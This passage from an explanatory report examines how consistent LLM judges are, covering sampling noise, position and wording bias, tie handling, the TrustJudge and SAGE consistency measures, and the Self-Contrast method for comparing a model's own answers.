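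The last part, call noise, is the average chance that two runs of the same prompt disagree. The interaction covers cases where the effect of order depends on the wording. Call noise made up 88.5% of the total for GPT-OSS and 76.3% for a Qwen3.6 model, but order was the largest part for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated sampling can therefore remove far more inconsistency from some judges than from others.

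Voting can increase inconsistency that doesn't come from sampling, such as disagreement between prompt wordings. Suppose a judge picks A in 60% of runs with one wording and B in 60% of runs with another. Single runs with the two wordings disagree 52% of the time. With unlimited votes, the first wording would always give A and the second would always give B, so they would disagree every time.

The way a vote handles ties also affects its accuracy. Feng and colleagues tested a vote of four calls, using two wordings in both orders, that returned no winner if verdicts tied for most common. On 120 new items, this vote was less accurate than a single call because every tie counted as a failure to answer. They also used test calls to decide in advance whether each judge should vote. Averaged over eight combinations of judge, temperature and tie rule, this was 3.4 points more accurate than always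 voting, but only 0.9 points more accurate than always using one call.

### Noise in a benchmark average

A benchmark averages over many items, so the noise on each one partly cancels without any extra judge calls. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a benchmark that ranks 39 language models on German public-sector tasks. GPT-4o Mini judged each of 200 outputs per task ten times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed.

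Its scores still varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation for a single output ranged from 0.043 for faithfulness, which measures whether the source text supports an answer, to 0.054 for noise sensitivity. If the errors are independent, averaging over 200 outputs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14, which leaves 0.003 to 0.004. A 95% interval for the average would then be about 0.012 to 0.015 wide. Dalerci and colleagues measured similar widths for their four metrics, from 0.009 to 0.021.

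The models' overall scores on summarisation ran from 0.46 to 0.78, so noise of this size can't make the worst model rank first. But 39 models fall in that range, so neighbours in the ranking are on average only 0.008 apart. Suppose two models' true averages differ by 0.005 and each measured average has a standard deviation of 0.0035. The difference between the measured averages then has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the worse model would come out ahead in about 16% of runs. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers. Some of their metrics don't use a judge, so the final ranking should be a little steadier than this calculation implies.

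Judging each item several times would reduce the noise further, but extra items are often a better use of the money. If items differ in difficulty with variance $\tau^2$, the judge's noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and each of $M$ items gets $N$ runs, the variance of the benchmark average is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MN}$$

If the number of calls, $MN$, is fixed, the second term stays the same and the first is smallest when $N = 1$. Repeated sampling makes more sense when new items are scarce, or when individual verdicts matter, as they do in training data.

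Neither approach reduces the variation between judges. When three different models scored the same outputs, their scores varied two to four times as much as GPT-4o Mini's scores did across reruns.

### Stopping when the vote is clear

A fixed number of votes per item is more than easy items need and too few for close ones. Adaptive stopping draws more samples only while the result is in doubt. Yagubyan suggests a simple version for pairwise comparisons, with 5 to 10 trials for every pair and 20 to 50 for pairs that remain borderline.

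A finer rule checks after every call and stops once one verdict leads the other by three votes. If the first three runs all prefer the short answer about the blue sky, the judge stops there. If the second run prefers the long answer and the rest prefer the short one, it stops after five. When each run independently gives the judge's more common verdict with probability $p$, the rule returns that verdict with probability $P$ and needs $\bar{n}$ calls on average:

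$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^3} \qquad\qquad \bar{n} = \frac{3(2P-1)}{2p-1}$$

| Chance of the more common verdict in one run | Chance the rule returns it | Average calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | >0.999 | 3.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.985 | 4.8 |
| 0.65 | 0.865 | 7.3 |
| 0.55 | 0.646 | 8.8 |

Applied to GPT-4o-mini's flip rates on Yagubyan's 29 questions, the rule would need an average of 4.5 calls per question and return the most common verdict 94.0% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a fixed vote of nine calls. In practice, a team would also set a maximum number of calls and report any item that reaches it as too close to decide.

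The rule reinforces systematic errors just as effectively. If only 30% of runs are right, it returns the right verdict 7% of the time, compared with 16% for a majority vote over a fixed five runs.

For scores, the equivalent is to make extra calls for the items whose averages are least certain. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, make the next call for the item with the largest $V_i/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of scores so far and $V_i$ is a cautious estimate of their variance. They tested the rule on 1,000 responses with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano as judges, simulating each call by drawing from 30 stored scores per response. They measured the worst-case error, which is the largest gap between any response's estimated average score and the judge's own true average for that response.

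When 50,000 calls were divided equally among responses, the worst-case error in GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores was 0.41. The adaptive rule reduced it to 0.27 with the same number of calls, while equal division only reached 0.29 with 100,000. Saha and colleagues conclude that the rule roughly halves the cost. Their results for two judges on four qualities only partly support this, because the rule did at least as well as equal division with twice as many calls in just four of the eight cases. The rule also used about 20,000 calls on a warm-up before it began adapting. Both totals are far more than most teams would pay for, at 50 and 100 calls per response.

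Adaptive sampling saves more when the question is simpler. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimated how many of 100 responses a judge would give the top score more than 75% of the time. Adaptive rules matched the accuracy of dividing calls equally among the responses while using 81–88% fewer calls, because a few calls are enough to show which side of 75% most responses fall on. The paper simulated these calls from the judges' token probabilities. With a less suitable statistical model, the same approach produced overconfident estimates, and its 90% intervals contained the true count only 13–23% of the time.

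A team could pass a close item to a stronger model or a person instead of collecting more votes. This works only if disagreement is a good sign of error. *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation* (Medina, 2026) found that it was, though in an experiment on answering science questions, not judging. Several models answered in rounds and saw one another's answers. They were right 81.1% of the time when they reached a firm consensus and 41.5% of the time when the procedure ended without one.

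Scatter was a much weaker sign of error for the judges in Lail and Markham's study. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict, the incorrect one had more scattered scores only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. Lail and Markham used the scatter in GPT-5.4 mini's scores to decide how many times GPT-5.4 should score each response, up to an average of two. This reached 74.9% accuracy at 1.6 times the cost of a single GPT-5.4 score, while averaging eight scores from the mini model reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the cost. Blending the two models' scores according to the scatter reached 80.2% on held-out items at 6.1 times the cost, no better than the 81.5% from eight GPT-5.4 scores at five times the cost.

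## What helps when order, wording or scoring format changes the verdict?

The simplest way to stop the order of two responses from deciding a verdict is to run the judge in both orders and average the results. Repeating the prompt in one order can't remove the order bias, because every run shares it.

Suppose a judge picks the first response in 80% of runs, whichever response that is. A majority vote over five runs in the same order then picks the first response 94% of the time. Two single runs in opposite orders disagree 68% of the time, while two five-run votes in opposite orders disagree 89% of the time, so voting makes the verdict more likely to change with the order. If the judge runs equally often in both orders, Response A's average share of the votes is (80% + 20%)/2 = 50%, which correctly reflects that the judge has no preference apart from position.

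With five runs in each order, the ten votes split 5–5 only 32% of the time, but 6–4 or closer 78% of the time. A team therefore needs to decide in advance how small a lead counts as a tie.

It also helps to pool the votes from both orders before choosing a winner, because taking a separate vote in each order discards the size of each majority. Suppose the judge picks A in 90% of runs when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Separate votes would usually pick different winners, and a team that treats such conflicts as ties would conclude that the responses are equal. With the same number of runs in each order, A would get about 65% of the pooled vote.

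### Balancing the positions

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early version of this method. In its experiments, ChatGPT compared its own answers to 80 questions with those of Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second, even though the prompt told the judge to ignore the order. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, and swapping the order changed its verdict on 46.3% of the questions, but on only 5% when Vicuna's opponent was a much weaker model.

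Their remedy has four steps:

1. Ask the judge to explain its evaluation before it scores the two responses from 1 to 10. The usual prompt at the time asked for the scores first, so the explanation could not influence them.
2. Sample $k$ outputs at temperature 1. Wang, Li and colleagues used $k = 3$.
3. Swap the responses and sample $k$ more.
4. Average all $2k$ scores for each response. The response with the higher average wins.

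They called the first two steps multiple-evidence calibration and the last two balanced-position calibration. If $S_R^i$ and $S_R'^i$ are response $R$'s scores in the first and second positions, its final score is

$$\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(S_R^i + S_R'^i\right)$$

Three of the researchers labelled the 80 questions by hand. The table shows how often each procedure matched their majority label.

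| Procedure | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one run | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Explanation first, one run | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Explanation first, three runs in one order | 58.7% | 53.2% |
| Explanation first, six runs in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Explanation first, three runs in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The last two rows cost the same, so comparing them is a fair test of swapping. Swapping gained 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, or roughly one to three questions out of 80. This is weak evidence that swapping improves accuracy, but the case for swapping doesn't depend on an accuracy gain, because a procedure that treats both positions equally can't favor either one.

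Wang, Li and colleagues also measured the entropy of the six verdicts on each question and had humans label the 20% (16 questions) with the most disagreement, which raised GPT-4's accuracy to 73.8%. These labels appear to be the same ones used as the answer key, so all 16 questions would automatically count as correct. The gain amounts to nine corrected questions. Labeling 16 random questions would have corrected about six, so disagreement between verdicts helped find mistakes, but only modestly.

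Order effects persist in newer judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. The longer summary had been winning about 74% of the time, so they made the summaries nearly equal in length. Four judges then compared the summaries in both orders and in two layouts, with the article before or after the summaries. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders when it had to choose a winner.

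| Judge | Article first: first twice | Article first: second twice | Article last: first twice | Article last: second twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favored the summary next to the article. Moving the article reversed DeepSeek's bias, so a correction fitted to one layout could increase the bias in another. Neither layout was best for every judge.

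The direction and strength of position bias also vary between judges on the same material. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined SummEval comparisons in which swapping the order of the two summaries changed a judge's verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 comparisons. It picked whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142, picking the second position both times in 68 and the first both times in 38. Swapping is useful here because it works without estimating which position a judge prefers.

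A stronger judge usually has less bias to correct. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the share of verdicts that changed after a swap fell from 32.0% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7.

Pointwise scoring avoids effects from the order of the responses, but the order of the rubric items can still affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order of rubric items with a balanced set of orders. Switching to the balanced set changed the top-ranked response in 21–38% of cases even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge. Balancing did not necessarily bring the scores closer to human ones, and shuffling the rubric at random was enough to improve the correlation with human scores. Random shuffling takes less compute than running every order, but it turns the order effect into noise between runs, so individual scores are less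 repeatable.

### Varying the wording

A prompt paraphrase ensemble applies the same idea to wording. A team writes several versions of the judging instructions, runs each in both orders and pools the verdicts. Two runs cover every possible order of a pair, but there are endless ways to phrase an instruction. Adding paraphrases therefore makes the result depend less on any one of them but never removes the dependence completely.

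For a fixed number of calls, using new wordings reduces the variance of the average vote more than repeating one wording, just as new items help a benchmark more than repeats do. Suppose answer A wins 60% of votes on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between wordings. The average of eight votes has a variance of 0.065 if they all use one wording and 0.030 if each uses a different one.

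Small changes in wording can alter many verdicts. Zarei and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether they allowed the judge to call the summaries equal. On items where the judge picked a winner under both prompts, the winner changed 10.2–24.4% of the time. The judges ran at temperature 0, but two still varied somewhat between identical calls, so wording may not account for every change.

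A judge's verdicts can change with the prompt even when its average error rate barely moves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tried several prompts with a small Qwen3 judge and found little difference in its overall rate of contradictions. This suggests the judge was about equally unreliable with each prompt, but it doesn't show that it gave the same verdicts.

Paraphrases must also keep the question's meaning. A judge would favor a different answer about the blue sky if asked "Which response is more accurate?" than if asked "Which response is more thorough?" Both verdicts would be sensible, and averaging them would only obscure the difference.

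### Making scores and comparisons agree

TrustJudge addresses two kinds of contradiction. In the first, a judge's scores conflict with its comparisons. Wang, Song and colleagues call the share of pairs where this happens the conflict ratio. In the second, the comparisons don't form a ranking. For this, they report the share of groups of four or five responses that contain a violation. If $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, even a tie between $x$ and $z$ counts as a violation.

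The remedy for conflicting scores is to ask for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, and use the mean of the judgment distribution in place of the score the judge writes. If $q_j$ is the normalised probability of the fine-grained score $s'_j$, then

$$S = \frac{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}{s'_{\max} - s'_{\min}} \sum_j s'_j\, q_j$$

where the fraction shrinks the result to the width of the original scale.

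How to compute $q_j$ is less clear. The paper describes normalising the model's logits, which would rescale the probabilities of the valid scores to sum to 1, but its printed formula exponentiates the probabilities, which pulls every score towards the middle of the scale. In one of the paper's examples, the judge gives a 62% probability to a score of 3 and 38% to a 4. The ordinary mean is 3.38, while the printed formula gives about 3.07. The ordinary mean is the better choice when applying the method.

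For comparisons, TrustJudge runs the judge in both orders and adds up the probabilities. Let $k$ be 1 if $x$ wins, −1 if $y$ wins and 0 for a tie, with each order's probabilities written from the point of view of the response it shows first. The total for each outcome is

$$m[k] = p_{xy}[k] + p_{yx}[-k]$$

and the outcome with the largest total becomes the verdict. Suppose that with $x$ first, the judge gives $x$ 70%, $y$ 20% and a tie 10%. With $y$ first, it gives $y$ 55%, $x$ 40% and a tie 5%. The judge's most likely verdict changes with the order, but the totals are 1.10 for $x$, 0.75 for $y$ and 0.15 for a tie, so $x$ wins.

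An alternative version keeps the verdict from the order with the lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is to the model. This also gives the same answer whichever order comes first. But when the two verdicts conflict, it discards one, and low perplexity doesn't necessarily indicate good judgment.

Wang, Song and colleagues tested these methods on answers to 580 questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The table shows the conflict ratio for ordinary five-point scores, G-Eval's probability weighting and TrustJudge. The later columns compare the usual two-order procedure with TrustJudge's summed probabilities. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that exactly matched human-checked labels.

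| Judge | Conflicts: ordinary scores | Conflicts: G-Eval | Conflicts: TrustJudge | Non-transitive groups of four | Non-transitive groups of five | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 54.7% → 17.8% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
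| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 24.3% → 6.0% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

Most of the reduction in score conflicts comes from using probabilities, since TrustJudge's conflict ratio was only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points lower than that of G-Eval, which also uses them. A finer scale didn't always help. For Llama 3.1 70B with normalised probabilities, the conflict ratio was 17.1% on the five-point scale and 17.9% on a 100-point scale in the same test. Even with the full TrustJudge method, scores and comparisons conflicted on 15–29% of pairs.

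The improvement in comparisons is much larger, but it depends on the usual procedure recording a tie whenever the two orders gave different verdicts. These artificial ties easily make a ranking inconsistent. If $x$ and $y$ tie only because the judge's verdict changed with the order, and $y$ and $z$ tie for the same reason, $x$ and $z$ may not tie. TrustJudge creates far fewer ties, so it avoids many of these inconsistencies.

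Any method that broke ties would have produced some of the accuracy gain of 1.2 to 6.9 points, since a tie counts as wrong whenever one response is better. The study does not compare its method with random tie-breaking, which would show how much the probabilities contributed.

Judges trained to reason were less consistent. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a conflict ratio of 58.8% with ordinary scores and 49.3% with TrustJudge, each about twice the original model's. If a model's token probabilities aren't available, a team can approximate the pairwise method by sampling several verdicts in each order and adding up the vote shares.

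### Finding contradictions without human labels

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests judges without human labels by checking for verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped and for inconsistent rankings. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, which takes 30 verdicts per question.

Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge prefers answer $i$ when it comes before answer $j$, −1 if it prefers $j$ and 0 for a tie. The first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs on which the two orders conflict:

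$$\text{IPI} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \neq -y_{ji}]$$

The second, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed:

$$\text{TOV} = \min_{O} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}[y_{ij} \neq p_{ij}]$$

where $O$ is a possible ranking and $p_{ij}$ is the verdict it implies.

The six answers come from models of very different ability on the easy items, but all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the hard items, so those are much closer in quality. The table shows instability for some of the 13 judges, all released by 2025. The judges wrote an explanation before giving a verdict in the main test and gave only the verdict in a second test.

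| Judge | Easy: explanation first | Easy: verdict only | Hard: explanation first | Hard: verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

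Even the best judge contradicted itself on a quarter of the hard pairs. A judge compares pairs like these when it picks the best of several outputs from one model, so this inconsistency matters for training as well as benchmarks.

Explaining before giving a verdict made 10 of the 13 judges more consistent on the easy items. On the hard items, seven became more consistent and six less, with large changes in both directions. An explanation may help a judge detect a clear difference, but when the answers are very similar, it may also give the judge more ways to justify either verdict. Teams would benefit from testing this on their own judge and material.

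TOV adds little to IPI. Every pair with conflicting verdicts requires at least one change, so TOV can't be lower than 15 times IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that minimum is 1.08 on the easy items and 3.75 on the hard ones, and the measured values were 1.091 and 4.079. Almost all the violations therefore came from order flips, so fixing order effects should fix most cycles too. Zarei and colleagues found the same pattern. When a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs in a group of three summaries, its preferences formed a cycle at most 1.7% of the time.

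People also did poorly on SAGE, with instability of 14.5% on a sample of easy items and 33.2% on hard ones. But different people saw the two orders, so these figures partly reflect differences in taste between people.

The researchers suggest that judges shift their criteria from one pair of answers to the next. To test this, they had a judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Instability fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%, so shifting criteria probably explain some of the contradictions, but most remained.

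SAGE also checked whether judges were consistent between scoring answers individually and comparing them directly. The judge scored each answer twice, and the researchers checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the direct comparison. The two formats agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones for GPT-5-Chat, and on 68.5% and 32.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B beat Gemini on hard pairs, with 40.3% agreement, even though it was the least consistent judge when the answers' order changed. Agreement between formats therefore doesn't reliably show which judge is best.

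### Removing a contradiction or calling it a tie

If a judge's verdict changes when two answers are swapped, recording a tie makes the final verdict independent of order, but it hides the contradiction and ignores any overall preference the judge showed across the two orders. Averaging the scores, votes or probabilities from both orders also removes the dependence on order but keeps that preference, and it still gives a tie when the verdict depended only on position. A fixed rubric makes some of these conflicts less likely to arise.

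Letting the judge itself call ties doesn't reliably make its verdicts more consistent. A judge that always called a tie would get a perfect score on both SAGE measures, but when Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option to their basic prompt, verdicts conflicted between orders more often in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's conflict rate rose from 27.1% to 39.2%. It picked opposite winners less often, but on 26.4% of pairs it picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other.

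They then had the judges compare summaries separately on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In some versions, the judge first wrote a separate assessment of each summary, and the same assessments went into the prompt for both orders. The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini with the article last.

| Procedure | Same winner in both orders | Tie in both orders | Verdicts conflict |
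|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 50.1% | – | 49.9% |
| Separate assessments | 65.5% | – | 34.5% |
| "Equal" option | 9.2% | 38.0% | 52.8% |
| Both | 13.2% | 59.0% | 27.8% |

When ties weren't allowed, separate assessments removed some contradictions, and the judge picked the same winner more often in five of the eight settings. Combining separate assessments with a tie option gave the lowest conflict rate in all eight, 44–65% lower than using neither. But most of this apparent improvement came from ties, and the judges picked the same winner less often in all eight settings.

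Some of those ties may be correct. With both additions, the median rate of conflict was 42.7% for informativeness but only 4.0% for fluency, on which judges often called a tie in both orders. A tie on fluency is plausible because modern models all write fluently, whereas two summaries of the same length can easily include different facts. Without human labels, the study can't distinguish ties between equally good summaries from ties where the judge missed a difference.

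## How does Self-Contrast work, and what did its experiments find?

Self-Contrast prompts a model to compare several of its own answers, turn the differences into a checklist, and use it to revise the answers. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested it on maths problems and translation, not on judging. On maths, it beat a majority vote by about two percentage points on average, with roughly the same number of model calls. The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current reasoning models. Related experiments suggest that a newer model can still benefit from reading several of its own answers, mainly when at least one of them is right.

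### Why ordinary reflection fails

In ordinary reflection, a model answers a question, evaluates its own answer and then revises it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with six models, using ten prompts for each, and found no significant improvement on any benchmark. GPT-3.5's average accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 76.6% to 75.8%.

Reflection corrected 48 of GPT-3.5's wrong answers, left 269 wrong, and changed 52 right answers to wrong ones. It corrected 15% of the wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of the right ones, but the number of right answers fell by four because GPT-3.5 had started with about three times as many right answers as wrong ones.

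In general, suppose a model answers correctly with probability $a$, keeps a right answer with probability $k$ when it reflects, and fixes a wrong one with probability $f$. Its accuracy after reflection is

$$a k + (1 - a) f$$

Reflection therefore helps only if the share of answers it fixes, $(1-a)f$, is larger than the share it spoils, $a(1-k)$. For GPT-3.5, these shares were 3.6% and 3.9%. This condition is harder to meet for more accurate models, because they have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. In *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and kept 96.8% of its right ones. Both rates are higher than GPT-3.5's, but GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1%.

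To find out why reflection fixed so little, Zhang and colleagues had the model evaluate each answer with ten differently worded prompts, then sorted the feedback by hand. They called the feedback overconfident if more than seven of the ten evaluations found no mistake, and inconsistent if the ten contained more than three different opinions. Of the 269 answers that stayed wrong after reflection, 53.5% received overconfident feedback and 45.3% received inconsistent feedback. Of the 52 correct answers that reflection made wrong, 65.4% received inconsistent feedback, and for another 31.1% most evaluations described a mistake that wasn't there.

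Because the wording changed each time, "inconsistent" here covers the effect of wording as well as sampling noise. The figures still show that reflection fails mainly at finding mistakes, since GPT-3.5 nearly always corrected the ones it could reliably find. Most of the ten evaluations identified the real mistake for about 22 wrong answers, and GPT-3.5 then fixed about 21 of those.

Overconfidence can be even more extreme in small models. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) had a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters check its own answers to 300 maths questions. The model marked every answer correct, so a method meant to retry after a wrong answer never retried.

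Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 evaluate and revise answers written by Llama 2 70B. The final accuracy was 8.4 points lower than when GPT-3.5 revised its own answers. They take this as a sign that models accept earlier answers too readily. But Llama 2 70B's answers were 24 points less accurate than GPT-3.5's before revision, so GPT-3.5 closed about two thirds of the gap. This may mean that a model is fairly good at fixing mistakes it would not have made itself.

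### How the method works

Self-Contrast assumes that a model can spot a difference between two answers more easily than a mistake in one. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 200 maths questions, each with a right and a wrong solution. The model correctly described how the two solutions differed in 171 cases, but correctly evaluated the wrong solution in only 140. Finding a mistake is harder because it requires knowing what the right step would be, while a difference is visible in the text. A comparison can show the model where to look, but the model still has to work out which answer is right.

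The paper illustrates the method with a Chinese sentence, 这个计划被枪毙. Taken literally, it describes a plan being shot to death, but it means that someone rejected the plan. The method has six steps:

1. The model writes between two and nine prompts for the question, each describing a different approach. For most questions it writes four. For the Chinese sentence it wrote five, including one for a literal translation and one for a freer translation.
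2. The model answers each prompt separately. The literal prompt produced "This plan was shot to death" and the freer one produced "This plan was axed".
3. Software sorts the answers into three groups by similarity of meaning and keeps one representative from each. In the example it kept three of the five translations.
4. The model compares each pair of representatives and states whether they differ, where they differ and why. Here the main difference was the choice of verb.
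5. In the same call, the model turns the differences into a checklist. In the example, the checklist calls for checking the Chinese sentence for metaphors and making sure the translation follows English usage.
6. The model receives the three answers, their differences and the checklist, and revises the answers until they agree. "Shot to death" fails the check for metaphors, while "axed" passes.

The grouping in step 3 uses an algorithm called K-medoids. If $r_i$ are the answers and $d$ measures how far apart two answers are in meaning, it looks for the set $M$ of three answers that minimises

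$$\sum_i \min_{m \in M} d(r_i, m)$$

Self-Contrast picks three answers so that every other answer is close to one of them. This removes near-duplicates, but it also removes information about how often each answer occurred. Suppose the model answers a maths problem with 25 under three prompts, 40 under a fourth and 20 under a fifth. A majority vote would return 25, but Self-Contrast may show the model each answer only once, without indicating that 25 was the most common. Minority answers then have a better chance of winning, whether they are right or wrong.

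The final agreement among the three revised answers is also not a sign that they are correct, because the model writes them all in one call and the prompt tells it to keep revising until they match. Agreement among three separate runs would be much stronger evidence.

### Results on maths and translation

Zhang and colleagues compared Self-Contrast with other methods on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of simpler maths word problems. In the debate method, three copies of a model discuss the question for three rounds. The table shows accuracy for some of the models and the average number of calls per question.

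| Method | Calls | GPT-3.5: GSM8K | GPT-3.5: SVAMP | GPT-4: GSM8K | Llama 2 70B: GSM8K | Llama 2 7B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 76.6% | 79.8% | 93.9% | 52.6% | 19.8% |
| Reflection | 3 | 75.8% | 80.5% | 95.1% | 49.3% | 17.0% |
| Model picks from eight samples | 9 | 76.3% | 81.2% | 93.1% | 54.6% | 16.2% |
| Debate | 9 | 83.8% | 84.1% | 93.5% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Majority vote of eight samples | 8 | 83.5% | 84.6% | 94.2% | 61.1% | 21.4% |
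| Self-Contrast | 7.8 | 84.4% | 89.0% | 95.4% | 64.2% | 20.5% |

Averaged over five models and both benchmarks, Self-Contrast gained 7.7 points over a single answer, and the majority vote gained 5.8. (The paper gives 7.2 for Self-Contrast, apparently because it lists one gain as 9.2 points when the accuracies differ by 14.0.) The vote therefore provides about three quarters of the improvement without any comparison or checklist. For GPT-3.5, the 4.4-point difference between the two methods on SVAMP is more convincing than the 0.9-point difference on GSM8K, which is about 12 questions out of 1,319.

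The comparison may also favour Self-Contrast. Every method ran at a temperature of 0.2, which is low for a vote because it makes the samples more alike. Self-Contrast gets much of its variety from the different prompts, so the low temperature probably hurts it less. Counting calls may also understate how much compute Self-Contrast uses, because its later calls take three full solutions as input, while each call in a vote takes only the question.

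On both maths benchmarks, Llama 2 7B, the smallest model, did worse with Self-Contrast than with a vote. On translation, it did worse with Self-Contrast than with a single answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it follows instructions too poorly to compare solutions properly. They suggest having ordinary software find the differences instead, for example by comparing two equations character by character.

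Translation is a more natural use for the method, because good translations of the same sentence are rarely identical, so a majority vote can't choose between them. The test used CommonMT, a set of Chinese sentences with idioms and metaphors, and BLEURT, an automatic measure of how similar each translation is to a reference. Self-Contrast raised GPT-3.5's score from 69.1 to 70.7 and Llama 2 70B's from 63.2 to 66.7, while Llama 2 13B barely improved and Llama 2 7B fell from 53.7 to 52.1. Debate reached 69.9 with GPT-3.5, so the method's advantage over other ways of using several answers was small there too.

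Self-Contrast was also much less likely than reflection to replace a right answer with a wrong one. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, reflection did this 52 times and Self-Contrast 11 times. Reflection also failed to correct 269 wrong answers, compared with 186 for Self-Contrast, and this difference made up about two thirds of the total reduction in errors. Simply showing the model more samples did not have the same effect. When GPT-3.5 read eight of its own samples, reflected on them and wrote a new answer, it replaced 73 right answers with wrong ones and failed to correct 245 wrong answers.

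### Which parts of the method matter

Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method and measured GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K again.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.4% |
| Five samples from one prompt instead of varied prompts | 81.8% |
| One random answer from each group | 81.2% |
| No checklist | 80.9% |
| Answers chosen at random, without grouping | 76.4% |

Choosing answers that differ from one another mattered most. Without the grouping step that does this, accuracy fell to about the level of a single answer. Each of the other changes removed roughly a third to a half of the gain, enough to put Self-Contrast below the majority vote's 83.5%, so its small advantage on this benchmark depends on all of its parts. On translation, removing the checklist lowered the score by only 0.1, perhaps because the model can act directly on a difference between two words.

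Another experiment tested whether comparison helps even when every answer is wrong. For each of 200 GSM8K questions, the researchers prepared one right solution, two wrong ones with similar mistakes, and a wrong one with a different mistake. They gave the model various combinations of these solutions and measured its accuracy after it reflected.

| What the model received | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
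| One wrong solution to evaluate | 70.1% |
| Two wrong solutions with similar mistakes | 70.9% |
| Two wrong solutions with different mistakes | 75.5% |
| One right and one wrong solution | 83.6% |

These results fit Zhang and colleagues' explanation. If two solutions contain different mistakes, each may be right at the step where the other is wrong, so comparing them draws attention to both steps. The comparison doesn't reveal a mistake that both solutions share.

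However, the experiment did not test how often the model would be right if it just solved the question again. The model was right 70.1% of the time after seeing only a wrong solution, although ordinary reflection had fixed just 15% of GPT-3.5's own wrong answers. This is probably because the researchers supplied the wrong solutions, often to questions the model could have solved by itself. If the model was GPT-3.5, as in most of the paper's analyses, it would have got about 77% right with no solutions to read. Comparing two different wrong answers may therefore have only undone the harm of reading them.

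Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, made the missing comparison using a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model either read four of its own solutions to a competition maths problem and wrote a new answer, or solved the problem again without seeing them.

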